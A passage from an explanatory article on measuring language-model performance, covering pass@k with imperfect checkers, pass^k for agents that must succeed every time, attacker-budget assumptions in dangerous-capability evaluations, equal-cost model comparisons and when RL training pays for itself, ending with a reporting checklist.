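The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which more samples can't raise. The second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one of the N samples, which approaches 1 as N grows. Iyengar proves this formula for a system that picks at random among the accepted answers, which gives the same result.

If p = 0.01, f = 0.01 and r = 0, pass@100 is 63%, but the system returns a correct answer only 44% of the time. With 1,000 samples, pass@k is nearly 100%, but the system is right only 50% of the time.

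Extra samples can even make a system less useful if wrong answers are costly. Suppose a model solves half of a set of problems with p = 0.5 and can't solve the rest, and the checker accepts every correct program and 5% of wrong ones:

| Maximum attempts | Correct program returned | Wrong program returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 36.9% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 45.2% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 47.6% | 22.4% |
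| 100 | 47.6% | 52.1% |

After a few attempts, most of the solvable problems have been solved, and nearly every program the checker accepts from then on is wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is four attempts. If the harm is eight times the benefit, it is better not to use the system.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern on HumanEval. They used the original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were really correct. When they penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, no matter how many attempts they made.

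How often the checker accepts a wrong program depends on which model wrote it. Iyengar reports that the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, probably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler. A weak model's accepted programs can still be wrong more often, because it writes many more wrong programs. If the weak model had p = 0.1 and the strong one p = 0.9 on every problem, 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

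Collecting more verdicts helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Iyengar analyzed verdicts from eight language models on MATH-500 answers and found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six models. Taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance of wrong answers grew by a larger factor, so the extra verdicts didn't help. On GPQA, the judges' errors were less alike, and with 64 samples, nine verdicts raised the success rate by 4.8 points.

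A strict checker can also be a mistake when there are few attempts. In Iyengar's data on an agent that fixes software bugs, a single attempt fixed 32.5% of the bugs. This fell to 25.1% when the attempt was returned only if a language model gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct, because the filter rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt to replace them.

### When every attempt has to succeed

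An agent that issues refunds or updates records has to succeed every time, so the measure to use is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. For a task with success rate p, pass^k is p^k. At p = 0.9 and k = 8, pass@8 is nearly 100%, but pass^8 is 43%.

Pass^k is the same as G-Pass@k when all k samples have to be correct, so the unbiased estimate from c successes in n samples is again C(c, k)/C(n, k). With 18 successes in 20 samples, the estimate of pass^8 is 35%. Substituting c/n for p in p^k gives 43%. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this substitution overestimates pass^k on average because p^k is convex, whereas it underestimates pass@k.

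Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass^k. A model that succeeds with probability 0.9 on every task has a pass^8 of 43%, while one that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^8 of 90%. Cover@τ would also distinguish them.

A sensible k is the number of times the agent will do the task before a person checks its work. For a 90% chance that 50 runs all succeed, the success rate per run, p, has to be at least 99.8%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 1,420 test runs without a failure.

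Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026), in *Pdb or Not to Be*, show how the choice of metric can change a ranking. They ran two models as coding agents three times on each of the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B | 56.7% | 65.4% | 47.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.7% | 68.8% | 44.8% |

GPT-OSS looks better for someone who can retry and check the answers, and Nemotron looks better for someone who needs consistency, but the differences are only about three points and may be noise.

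The gap also appears on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them, arranged in groups of four closely related versions. The top five of 18 models scored 96% to 98% at pass@1, and 100% when one success in four was enough. They averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related versions.

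These scores probably understate how well models do on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built the groups from prompts that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. Even so, a pass@1 of 97% doesn't guarantee that a model will keep getting the same kind of question right.

### Evaluations of dangerous capabilities

Some evaluations test whether a person could use a model to cause serious harm, for example by breaking into a computer system. An attacker may need only one success, so pass@1 can greatly understate the risk. If the attacker can retry and tell when an attempt has worked, pass@k is the right measure. At p = 0.001, one attempt almost always fails, but 3,000 attempts, which would cost $6,000 at $2 each, have a 95% chance of at least one success.

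An arbitrarily large k is no better, because it makes almost any model look dangerous. The evaluator should instead state what resources the attacker has and derive k from them. The table shows how much this matters for a task with p = 0.001:

| Assumption about the attacker | k | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Has $10,000 and pays $2 per attempt | 5,000 | 99.3% |
| Loses access after 20 attempts | 20 | 2.0% |
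| Has $10,000 and needs a $3,000 laboratory test to check each attempt | 3 | 0.3% |

Each assumption needs a justification. An attacker who loses access might open another account, and one who can run the model on their own computers can't be cut off at all. Pass@k also overstates what an attacker would achieve if, like the imperfect checker above, they can't tell working instructions from plausible nonsense.

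A test with no successes rules out less than it seems to. If a model fails a task n times, the 95% upper bound on its pass@k is

1 − 0.05^(k/n)

This comes from putting the upper bound on p after n failures into the formula for pass@k. After 200 failures, the upper bound on pass@200 is still 95%. To lower the bound to 10%, the evaluator needs about 28 times as many failed attempts as the attacker is assumed to make, which is 569 for k = 20 and about 142,000 for k = 5,000. Running 142,000 attempts is rarely practical, so a claim about thousands of attempts will usually depend on a forecast and its assumptions.

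For a safeguard, success means blocking the attack, and the relevant measure is pass^k. A safeguard with an independent 99.9% chance of blocking each attempt has only a 37% chance of blocking 1,000 in a row.

### Comparing models at equal cost

Two models compared at the same k can use very different numbers of tokens. Suppose model A has a success rate of 0.3 and uses 2,000 tokens per attempt, while model B has a success rate of 0.4 and uses 8,000. With four attempts each, B has an 87% chance of at least one correct answer and A has a 76% chance. With 32,000 tokens each, B still gets four attempts but A gets 16, which raises A's chance to 99.7%. If nothing can check the answers and the user needs a single attempt to be right, B is still the better model.

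Token counts aren't enough when the models differ in size, since a token from a larger model usually costs more. Iyengar estimates the cost of a sample as

(number of parameters)^γ × number of tokens

With γ = 1, this measure approximates the amount of computation, and with γ = 0 it weights every token equally. On CodeContests, always using the strongest of three models was the best choice for γ up to 0.5. At higher values of γ, that strategy scored 0.9 points less than the best allocation.

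Time can be the limiting resource. In the olympiad competition, Nitarach had five hours on one processor for all 50 problems. Going from 8 to 32 attempts with the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, left less time for each attempt, and the success rate per attempt fell from 61% to 52%. The score fell from an average of 31 problems to 26. The size of the drop is uncertain because there was only one run with 32 attempts, and the three runs with 8 attempts ranged from 28 to 35.

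The compute used to choose an answer counts as well. On a set of shorter search questions, Zhou and colleagues got 43.3% with their selector and eight runs per question, close to the 43.6% from a vote over 64 runs. For a set of 3,125 questions, the selector took 0.27 hours on one graphics processor. Three methods that used a 32-billion-parameter language model to write a final answer took 3.3 to 70 hours.

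Comparing at equal budgets is especially important for systems that combine models or tools. In Magnuson and colleagues' study, GPT-OSS-120B fixed 56.7% of the bugs in one run with an ordinary command line. Adding a second command-line run raised the share fixed at least once to 64.7%, while adding a run with a debugger instead raised it to 60.0%. Comparing the mixed pair only with the single run would therefore make the debugger look helpful. The debugger runs also used about twice as many tokens per solved bug.

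Ma and Zhang found something similar when they let a stronger model override a weaker model's vote. The combination used 16 samples from the weaker model and eight from the stronger one. When the weaker model was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a vote over the stronger model's eight samples alone was always more accurate than the combination.

### When training pays for itself

If attempts can be checked perfectly, the expected cost of a solution is the cost per attempt divided by p. Suppose an attempt costs $0.02 and RL raises p from 0.01 to 0.4. The cost per solution falls from $2.00 to $0.05, a saving of $1.95. If the training costs $20,000, it pays for itself after about 10,260 solutions.

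The result depends on what else changes:

| Case | Base model, cost per solution | Trained model, cost per solution | Solutions needed to recover $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $2.00 | $0.05 | 10,260 |
| The trained model's attempts cost three times as much | $2.00 | $0.15 | 10,810 |
| Each check costs $0.10 | $12.00 | $0.30 | 1,710 |
| The base model already has p = 0.1 | $0.20 | $0.05 | 133,300 |

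Training recovers its cost after far fewer solutions when checks are expensive, because the base model needs 100 checks per solution. It takes far more solutions when the base model is already fairly good. Someone who needs only a few hundred solutions is probably better off sampling the base model more.

If success rates differ between problems, the developer has to calculate the cost for each problem before averaging. If RL has made some problems harder for the model, the cheapest approach may be to try the trained model first and then use the base model on the problems that remain unsolved.

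An imperfect checker strengthens the case for training. If the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, about half of the accepted answers are correct for the base model (p = 0.01), compared with 98.5% for the trained model (p = 0.4). Drawing more samples from the base model would not close that gap.

### Reporting checklist

1. Say what decision the result is for and who or what will check the attempts.
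2. Give pass@1, pass@k and pass^k from the same samples, with standard errors.
3. Explain where k comes from, such as a budget, a time limit or the number of runs between human checks.
4. If there is no reliable check, give the accuracy of the vote or selector next to pass@k for the same number of samples.
5. Give the checker's rates of false acceptance and false rejection, measured on the model being tested.
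6. Give the tokens and total cost per attempt, including checks and selection, and the cost per correct solution.
7. For dangerous capabilities, state the attacker's assumed resources and ability to check results, and give an upper bound for every task with no successes.
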